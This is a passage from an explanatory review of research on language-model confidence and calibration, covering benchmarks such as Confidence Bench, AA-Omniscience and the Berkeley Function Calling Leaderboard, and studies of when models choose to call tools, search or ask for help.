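How researchers ask for confidence also affects how much it changes with difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three older models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Asking for the confidence and the answer in separate prompts made it more sensitive and reduced overconfidence on MMLU and GPQA. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its confidence but not its accuracy.

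### Equally accurate models with different confidence

*Confidence Bench* allows a comparison of newer models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning:** where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
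- **Mathematics:** calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- **Word lookup:** for example, the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable questions:** for example, the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The categories separate kinds of difficulty that science exams mix, though none of them is a science exam. Difficulty seems to cause overconfidence mainly when the model fails to detect it. The best models were underconfident on unknowable questions, which are as hard as questions can be. These models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess is right, but were right more often than that, perhaps because the options contained clues. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model, was slightly underconfident on these questions, although it was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning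 and word lookup.

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate of the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, with an accuracy of 76%. But both models' Brier scores round to 0.103, and the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. Opus matching Gemini's score with lower accuracy is more informative, since the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

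Models of similar accuracy give stronger evidence. All the rows below have an accuracy of about 70%.

| Tested | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |

A model that always stated 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.21. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better than always stating 70%. GPT-5 Nano's score should be read with some caution because the model gave no usable answer in 18.7% of cases, often for copyright reasons. The researchers counted each of these as a random guess at 25% confidence, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875. The penalty for a wrong answer at 90% confidence is 0.81, so refusing can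 improve the score of a model that would otherwise be confidently wrong.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, much worse than either of the older Gemini 2.5 models. More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but at high effort the score was 0.121.

### Does a model know its own strengths?

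A model could be fairly well calibrated without any information about its own abilities, by recognizing questions that language models usually get wrong and lowering its confidence on those. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for what they call "individuated metacognition", a model's ability to judge its own chances on a question, beyond what any model could judge and without first solving it.

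Before attempting each question, the models answered yes or no to whether they could solve it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general facts, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Some models answered yes far more often than others, so simple correlations would understate how similar their judgments were. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that each yes or no came from a hidden continuous judgment falling above or below a cutoff, which could differ between models.

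On the factual questions, the models roughly agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in their cutoff for saying yes. A model that said yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Overconfidence therefore depends partly on the model.

The main test compares models in pairs. If both models' confidence matches their abilities, Model A should do better than Model B on a question that A rates as solvable and B rates as unsolvable. Kendall's tau, a correlation, measures this over all the questions. It is 1 when differences in confidence agree perfectly with differences in performance, and 0 when the two are unrelated. Its average was 0.037 on the general facts questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

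Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. If model A is better than model B at everything and also says yes more often, its extra confidence will tend to coincide with extra right answers. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

The exception was a set of competition mathematics problems, with an average of 0.072. Many reasoning models had solved these problems while deciding whether they could. The relation was significant only between a reasoning model and a model without such training, not between two reasoning models. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, since the model has done the task instead of judging its ability in advance. That is right for their question, but a user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer has no reason to object to the model solving the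 problem first.

They also asked one model per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. On general facts, this predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average vote of all the models reached 0.750. For GPT-4o on academic subjects, the two were equal, at about 0.63. The comparison slightly favors the group, because averaging over 20 different models removes errors peculiar to any one of them. Still, no model's own confidence clearly beat the group's average vote on any benchmark, though it should have on at least one if the model could judge its own abilities well.

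The text a model writes while judging its confidence may contain some useful information. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical classifier using features such as the text's length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" predicted success better than the model's own repeated judgments. The classifier's AUROC was 0.706 for GPT-4o on academic subjects.

A yes-or-no answer leaves out much of the information about a model's confidence, since a model would answer yes whether it put its chance of success at 55% or 95%. The result also applies only to confidence before an attempt, whereas in *Confidence Bench* and Humanity's Last Exam, models give their confidence together with the answer.

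### AA-Omniscience and the "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience measures whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short factual answer, such as the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no tools, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

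If there are p partly correct responses, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. In late 2026 it varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, while the scores it lists for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, imply a rate of about 57%. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on the earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

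As on LAB-Bench, declining doesn't reveal the model's probability of being right, so these figures measure willingness to guess rather than calibration. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100, all of them right, and correctly gives its best guess on each of the other 40 a 10% chance of being right. If it declines those 40, its hallucination rate is 0%. If it guesses, it gets about four right and 36 wrong, and its rate is 100%. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both cases. The prompt doesn't specify how bad a mistake is, so the model has to choose its own threshold for answering.

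Models with very different hallucination rates can also be wrong in about the same share of their answers. At the 2025 launch, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, GPT-5 was right on 44% of the questions it answered and Haiku on 42%, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's.

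Learning more can even raise the rate. A model that gets 20 questions wrong and declines to answer another 20 has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of those it declined, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it makes no new mistakes.

For this reason, even a very good model can have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current test with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it doesn't get right, or about 57%. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its index of model ability, with twice as much weight on accuracy.

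The firm shows its results for science, engineering and mathematics only as colors on a chart, with a separate color scale for each subject area. In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues ranked Grok 4 first in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in that area and sixteenth overall.

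## Why is tool use tested, and can confidence tell a right tool call from a wrong one?

In AA-Omniscience, a model with low confidence in its answer can only guess or decline to answer. A model with tools can also look the answer up or calculate it. To use a tool, it writes a function call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a call to a weather service might supply the place "Sydney" and the number of days, 5. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result.

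In tests of small open models, confidence separates right tool calls from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. Confidence is more weakly related to whether a model makes a call, and some models ask for help even when asking is certain to lower their score.

### Reasons for testing tool use

Tool use is tested mainly because some wrong calls do damage that nobody can undo. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) compares two mistakes. In the first, a user asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won, and the model looks up Venus Williams, so the user gets a wrong number. In the second, a user asks the model to remove a file called "slash.txt", and it issues a command that deletes the whole file system. People can doubt a wrong answer after reading it, but software may execute a call at once, so a warning has to come before the call runs.

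Function calls are also easy to mark because they have a fixed form. A program can compare the function and its arguments with the expected ones, so no human or model has to judge the answer. Blind guessing almost never produces a right call, but it succeeds a quarter of the time on four-option questions. The marking can still be too strict. Subramani and colleagues count a call as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so a harmless difference in how the model writes a place name would count as an error.

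Finally, tools add uncertainty from outside the model. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) points out that a tool may be a fallible classifier or retrieval system, and that most methods for measuring confidence ignore this. If a model makes the right call 95% of the time and the tool then returns the right result 80% of the time, both steps succeed only 76% of the time. A confidence score based only on the model's call would be about 19 points too high.

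Confidence can therefore refer to three things. For a question about rain in Sydney, it can be the probability that the request needs a tool, that the particular call is right, or that the final forecast is right. A call can be right but unnecessary, or right but followed by a wrong result. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that confidence about whether to call a tool and confidence in the final answer can be wrong in different ways, so that one is too high while the other is too low. The mistakes also do different kinds of harm, since a needless call wastes time or adds misleading text, while a missing call can lead to an invented answer. The survey concludes that each decision needs its own calibration and threshold. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) studies a separate question, how different types of tools affect confidence in the final answer.

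### The Berkeley leaderboard as a test of confidence

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of whether models write correct calls. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, turned it into a test of confidence. They used five of its task types:

- **Simple** (400 requests): one function is available and the model must call it once, for example to find the area of a triangle.
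- **Multiple** (200 requests): several functions are available, and the model must choose the right one.
- **Parallel** (200 requests): the model must call a function more than once, for example to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5.
- **Parallel-Multiple** (200 requests): the model must choose among several functions and make several calls.
- **Irrelevance** (240 requests): the available function can't do the job, so the model should make no call. One request asks for the area of a triangle when the only function calculates body mass index.

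A program marks each response by converting it into a syntax tree, which represents the function's name and the value of each argument, and comparing the tree with the expected answer. Spacing and the order of named arguments make no difference. Ye and colleagues left out responses that the program could not parse, about 3.4% of the total on the first four tasks, because those calls would never run.

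They tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for several measures of confidence.

| Measure of confidence | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-Multiple | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average token probability | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
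| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Length of the call | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The first measure adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks calls in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Semantic entropy is a relative of answer consistency. It groups the samples that amount to the same call and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups:

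$$H = -\sum_{k} P(c_k)\,\log P(c_k).$$

Here P(cₖ) is group k's share of the probability. The entropy is 0 if all the samples are the same call and rises as they differ more.

The probability of the whole call did at least as well as semantic entropy, although it needs one response instead of ten. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the AUROC of a single model on one task, which is about 0.05. Ye and colleagues narrowed the difference by grouping samples by syntax tree instead of exact text. Using more samples or a higher temperature eliminated it on the first four tasks, but took much more computation than reading the probabilities of one call. Ye and colleagues didn't test Deg or EigV, the measures of similarity between samples that did best in the comparison by Ou and colleagues.

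Sampling was much more useful in the tests by Müller and colleagues, where every sample followed a new chain of reasoning. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the models wrote the call directly, and the list of functions in the prompt left them few choices. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary factual questions. In one typical error, a model added an argument for the year 1882 that the expected answer did not contain. All its samples repeated the error and differed only in harmless punctuation, so the entropy did not reveal the error once equivalent calls were grouped. However, the token that began the unwanted argument had a somewhat lower probability, which lowered the probability of the whole call.

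### Why the AUROC of a mixture is not an average

Software that decides whether to execute a tool call will usually apply one confidence threshold to all kinds of requests. Its accuracy on a mixture of tasks is the average of its accuracies on the separate tasks, weighted by the number of calls in each. AUROC on a mixture is not a weighted average of this kind, because it compares pairs of calls, including pairs from different tasks.

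Let r and w be the numbers of right and wrong calls on a task, and let Aₛₜ be the chance that a right call on task s has higher confidence than a wrong call on task t, with ties counted as half. The AUROC of the mixture is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_s \sum_t r_s\, w_t\, A_{st}}{\sum_s r_s \;\sum_t w_t}.$$

Testing tasks separately only measures how well confidence ranks right calls above wrong calls from the same task. Suppose a model makes 80 right and 20 wrong calls on each of two tasks. Its confidence is 0.9 in right calls and 0.8 in wrong calls on the first task, and 0.6 and 0.5 on the second. Each task has a perfect AUROC of 1. When the tasks are combined, the AUROC falls to 0.75, because right calls on the second task rank below wrong calls on the first, and these make up a quarter of all pairs of one right and one wrong call.

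Mixing tasks can also raise the AUROC. A model might have 0.9 confidence in every call on an easy task and be right 90% of the time, and have 0.3 confidence in every call on a hard task and be right 30% of the time. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on each task but 0.81 on an equal mixture, only because its confidence is higher on the easy task.

Ye and colleagues' results show both effects. Average token probability scored at least 0.72 on each task but 0.71 on the four combined. Length scored at most 0.58 on any single task but 0.61 on the four combined, probably because requests that need several calls have longer answers and more errors. The score for the probability of the whole call hardly changed, which is a good reason to prefer that measure when requests vary.

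### Calibration of function calls

Here too, good discrimination did not go with good calibration. If 57 of a call's 60 tokens have a probability of 1 and the other three have 0.9, the probability of the whole call is 0.9³, or about 0.73, the lowest token probability is 0.9, and the average is 0.995. In the tests, average token probability was severely overconfident, because the many predictable brackets and names outweigh the few doubtful tokens, while the probability of the whole call was underconfident. The lowest token probability had the best calibration of the measures in the table, with an ECE of 0.075 compared with 0.147 for the whole call. These figures use a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

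Counting only the tokens that can change a call's meaning, such as argument values, reduced the whole call's error to 0.091 but had no statistically significant effect on AUROC.

An AUROC in this range still allows a useful check. Withholding the 30% of calls with the lowest adjusted confidence raised accuracy from just under 92% to 96% on Simple and from 79% to 86% on Parallel-Multiple. Out of every 100 calls on Parallel-Multiple, the harder task, this check withholds about 11 wrong calls and 19 right ones. About 10 wrong calls still go through, which may be acceptable for playing songs but not for moving money.

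Confidence is less useful for catching cases where the model should not have called a tool at all. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 configurations of open models on BFCL requests, some of which no available tool could serve. At thresholds that blocked 5% of the necessary calls, filtering by the probability of the whole call blocked only 20.6% of the inappropriate ones. Filtering by P(True) blocked 37.2%, even though P(True) had an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would block far too many necessary calls.

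In one case, Gemma-3-4B used the body mass calculator to find the area of a triangle and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Once a model has started such a call, the rest may be easy to complete, so most of its tokens can have high probability even though the tool is wrong. Malagnino and colleagues therefore added a measure of whether the tool fits the request, which they read from the model's internal state, and stopped 52.2% of the inappropriate calls. The thresholds did not carry over well to new requests. One set to block 5% of necessary calls on expert-written requests blocked 18.8% of them on requests from real users.

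### When should software execute a call?

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how bad each mistake is. Subramani and colleagues assign a value to each of four outcomes: executing a right call (tp, for true positive), executing a wrong one (fp, false positive), withholding a right one (fn, false negative) and withholding a wrong one (tn, true negative). If a call has a chance p of being right, the expected value of executing it is p × tp + (1 − p) × fp, and the expected value of withholding it is p × fn + (1 − p) × tn. Executing is better when

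$$p\,(tp - fn) > (1-p)\,(tn - fp),$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{tn - fp}{(tn - fp) + (tp - fn)}.$$

The numerator is the gain from stopping a wrong call, and the other term in the denominator is the gain from letting a right call through. In the simplest case, completing the task is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so tp = 1 and tn = fn = 0. If a wrong call does as much harm as a right one does good, fp = −1 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, fp = −9 and the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalties for wrong answers at these thresholds.

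Withholding a right call can also lose points. If it loses one point (fn = −1) and fp is still −9, the threshold falls to 9/(9 + 2), or about 0.82.

The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. At fp = −9, executing calls that are right 80% of the time scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point per call. A model that states 95% confidence in these calls executes them all and takes that loss, while one that states 80% stays below the threshold and avoids it.

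Expected tool-calling utility is the average number of points per request when software follows this rule. Subramani and colleagues measured it for three versions of Llama 3 on 750 test requests from a set called STE (simulated trial and error), which covers 50 programming interfaces. GPT-3.5 Turbo had helped generate the requests and identify the right calls by running them.

Their own method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimation), uses the states of the successive layers in which a language model processes text. It converts each layer's state into a provisional output and measures how similar that output is to the final call, on the theory that a call that changes sharply in the last few layers is less trustworthy. A small classifier, trained on 1,500 examples with known answers, combines these similarities with the call's token probability. The table compares the best version of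 MICE with token probability alone, before and after histogram recalibration.

| Model | Confidence | ECE (smooth) | Utility at fp = −1 | Utility at fp = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Token probability | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0 |
| | MICE | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token probability | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0 |
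| | MICE | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Token probability | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| | MICE | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

Never making a call scores 0, so at fp = −9 switching the tools off would have been better than relying on raw token probabilities. The negative scores mean that fewer than 90% of the calls with confidence above 0.9 were right, so token probability was overconfident on STE. On BFCL, however, the probability of the whole call was underconfident. One likely reason for the difference is that the BFCL models were more accurate. They were right on 79% to 92% of calls, depending on the task, while Llama 3 8B was right on only about 42% of the STE calls, judging by the utilities at a low penalty.

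Recalibration removed the losses but added little utility, presumably because the software then withheld nearly every call at the higher threshold. For Llama 3 8B, MICE had almost the same calibration error as recalibrated token probability but three times the utility at fp = −1, because it was better at identifying the right calls. Its utility of 0.100 was still far below the score of about 0.42 that this model would get if the correctness of every call were known. At fp = −9, MICE's advantage over recalibration was statistically significant for only two of the three models. MICE also lost most of its advantage on interfaces missing from its training examples, and it can't be used on commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible.

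### Does low confidence lead a model to search?

The decision to call a tool depends on the model's chance of being right without it. If that chance is p, the chance of being right with the tool is q, and the call costs c points, calling is worthwhile when

$$p < q - c.$$

If a search engine leads to the right answer 90% of the time and each search deducts 0.1 points, a model should search whenever its confidence is below 80%.

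In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices follow their confidence. They used 400 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and small models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model first answered a question without tools, and the researchers measured its confidence both as a stated number and by a version of P(True). In a separate conversation, the model saw the same question and could use a search tool. The prompt said the tool would give reliably correct answers and told the model to search only if it was unsure.

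The confidence level that counts as unsure might reasonably differ between models, so Pal and colleagues didn't fix a threshold. They sorted each model's questions into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of 1 means the model searched less with each step up in confidence, and 0 means no relation. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and those for Mistral with stated confidence and Llama with P(True) were close to 0. Some models answered directly when their confidence was near zero, and some searched when it was high.

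A model can get a perfect score of 1 on this measure while rarely searching. If it searched on 10% of the questions in its least confident group, 9% in the next and so on down to 1%, it would score 1 despite skipping the search on 90% of the questions in its least confident group. Chance can also lower a model's score. Each group has only about 40 questions, so some models that tend to search more when their confidence is lower will still miss a perfect score by chance alone.

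Better-calibrated models were only somewhat more likely to search when they should. Across the seven models, the correlation between calibration and consistent searching was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.46 for the P(True) measure, but seven models are too few to establish either correlation. The same paper also tested betting and standing by an answer under challenge, where the correlations were mostly weaker. The average correlation across all the tests was 0.17. When betting on future events, each model chose the side favored by its own forecast at most 79% of the time.

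A well-calibrated model does not necessarily act on its confidence. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 30%, and these figures match how often the answers are right. If it decides by coin toss whether to search, its calibration is still perfect, but it is no more likely to search when its confidence is low.

One objection is that the model's stated confidence may not be its real confidence, so its choice to search might follow a better internal estimate. Pal and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the mismatch. Their tests can't settle this, because the mismatch would look the same whether the confidence measurement or the decision to search was at fault.

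### Asking for help at a certain loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that partly avoids this objection. Seven open models could answer 2,291 multiple-choice questions themselves or hand them to an expert with a stated accuracy. They earned 1 point for a right answer from either source and lost a stated number of points for consulting the expert. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert scored −0.5, while a wrong answer without help scored 0, so asking was a mistake at any level of confidence. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of the questions.

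Confidence did affect how often the models asked the expert. When there was no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth. But they hardly took the terms of the offer into account. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 points made four models ask more often, by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

When asking for help carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% changed how often the models asked by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Under the rule p < q − c, asking should have increased by 42 to 72 percentage points. A preference for correct answers over a higher score seems unlikely to explain this, because it should also have led the models to ask much more often when the expert was better.

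All seven models read the cost correctly at least 97.4% of the time and almost always picked the larger of two numbers, but some often misread the figure for their own accuracy. All of them struggled to combine the numbers. In a purely numerical task that gave their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, while always choosing the same action would score 50%. When the prompt stated the expected score of each action, they chose the better one 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

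The researchers had switched off reasoning mode in the seven models, and reasoning might have helped with the arithmetic. They also ran a smaller version with 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol. At the highest cost, 16 of these clearly asked on more than half the questions, so the problem is not limited to a few models.

### When searching makes the answer worse

A real search engine does not come with a stated accuracy. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared whether models chose to search with whether searching would have helped. The models described 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, once without web search, once with a required search and once with the choice of whether to search. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. The percentages in the table show how often the model searched.

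| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither model was really deciding when to search. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the best policy would but gained nothing from searching, so it must often have searched for the wrong entities.

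The last column overstates what better decisions could achieve, because it takes the higher of two scores for each entity after both are known. Two attempts without a tool would also differ by chance, and choosing the better one each time would beat the average of both.

GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the entities well without help, but requiring it to search made 32% of those descriptions worse. Searching improved 44% of the other 350. Low confidence is therefore a sign that a model needs help, but it doesn't show that searching will help.

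Models' internal states may hold better information about when they need a tool than their choices show. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these states, and it was generally better than the model's own statement at predicting which questions the model would fail without searching. Predicting whether the search would help was much less reliable. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a similar classifier with one small Qwen model, which reached 88.5% accuracy with 0.58 calls per task. At a comparable setting, asking the model whether it could manage without tools led to more calls and lower accuracy.

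### Training models to call tools only when unsure

An early way to connect confidence with tool use was to take the decision to call a tool away from the model. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024), a separate module measures the uncertainty of the model's first answer and calls a tool only if the uncertainty is too high. If the answer is still too uncertain after that, the agent asks a person.

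Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, instead trained two small models to decide when to call a tool. They sampled several answers to each training question and estimated how reliably the model could answer it without a tool, using either the agreement among the answers or the share that were correct. They then trained the models to answer directly when the estimate was high and to call a tool otherwise. The score was accuracy minus a penalty for each call, which was 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search and 0.6 for consulting a stronger model. Training cut tool use by nearly half and kept accuracy close to that of always using the tool. Estimates based on the share of correct answers worked better than those based on agreement, as one would expect if models sometimes repeat the same error.

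Rewarding a model only for making the right decision can make its confidence less reliable. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user for missing details and admitting that it couldn't help. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.5%. But the share of its wrong decisions that had low uncertainty, measured by token probability, rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. When it should have called a tool, it answered directly in 24.8% of cases, up from 17.1%.

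Zhou and colleagues then made part of the reward depend on the gap in token probability between right and wrong decisions. Accuracy rose to 80.8%, unjustified direct answers fell to 5.1%, and wrong decisions again had visibly higher uncertainty than right ones. The comparison covers only one small model, but it fits Mei and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence after reinforcement learning.

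You et al. also trained three of their models to weigh confidence against cost. After training, the models lost 59% to 87% fewer points through bad decisions on new questions of the same kind. But they became less consistent when accuracy and cost changed together in a way that left the value of asking unchanged.

In a further test, eight models could answer each of 2,000 trivia questions or pass it to a larger model. With all the answers held fixed, an ordinary program passed on a question when the model's stated confidence was lower than the larger model's accuracy minus the cost of passing it on (p < q − c). The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. But it did just as well when it used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer. The gain therefore came from weighing the larger model's accuracy and the cost correctly,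 and stated confidence didn't help the program choose which questions to pass on.

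## Does access to search or code make a model more overconfident?

Search helps models get more answers right, and in most comparisons accuracy rises by more than confidence, so the models become less overconfident overall. A model may still become more confident in its answer after searching the web or running a program, whether or not the tool helped. In one small model, search raised confidence in wrong answers and running code lowered it.

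### One small model with and without tools

The contrast between search and code comes from a pilot study in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, they told it in a prompt that it could call one. In the third, they used a version trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool over several turns.

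Models had access to a search engine for two sets of factual questions: Natural Questions (real Google queries) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article). They had access to a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems: MATH-500 and two years of AIME, an American competition for high school students.

The study's measure is mean confidence on incorrect predictions:

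$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} p_i$$

Here D is the set of questions that the model got wrong under all three conditions, and pᵢ is its confidence in its answer to question i. Using only shared mistakes keeps the questions the same across conditions. Otherwise, if a tool helped the model solve the easier questions, only harder ones would remain among its mistakes, and its confidence could change for that reason alone.

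| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool, prompted, trained | Confidence on shared mistakes: no tool, prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 0.879, 0.901, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 0.859, 0.911, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 0.968, 0.915, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 0.968, 0.904, 0.879 |
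| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 0.971, 0.913, 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose at each step with search and fell at each step with code. The researchers report that the differences between no tool and trained tool use are statistically significant for both search and code.

### Why search and code might differ

The researchers call search an evidence tool, because it brings in outside information, and the code interpreter a verification tool, because it runs code and returns a definite result. When a program has a syntax error or crashes, the interpreter returns an error message, which gives the model a reason to doubt its work. A search engine almost always returns text, even when none of it answers the question. The model may then assume that a page supports its answer because the page shares words with the question, and treat having searched as sufficient checking.

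The researchers accept that a program can also run without errors and give a wrong answer, as GPT-4's program for the SciBench radiation problem did. The boundary between the two types is not sharp either. They count database queries as verification, but a query can run without errors and return the wrong records.

The pilot study did not test this explanation, which it could have done by hiding the error messages. Two other studies support the part about search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the answer to a question, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Average confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on the right topic but did not answer the question. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, but calibration error increased by about a third.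 So more text can make a model more confident even when the text is useless. However, the models always had the passage containing the answer, so the study does not show how confident they would have been with no passages.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on the same 1,188 questions with and without search. Half of the questions have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also lowered how often they declined to answer the unanswerable ones, from about 54% of the time to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average drop among the other eight was only 2.5 percentage points.

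The content of the search results made a much larger difference. If all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, models declined 89% to 99% of the time, but if all of it seemed to support an answer, they declined only 16% to 20% of the time. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, since people rarely write pages about what nobody knows. This fits the idea that search seldom gives a model a reason to stop. Some of the difference in how often models declined may come from the questions, because those whose search results indicate no answer may also be more obviously unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents of this kind per question to the collection, models declined only 3.6 percentage points more often, though the new documents may have ranked too low for the models to see them.

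### What the measure leaves out

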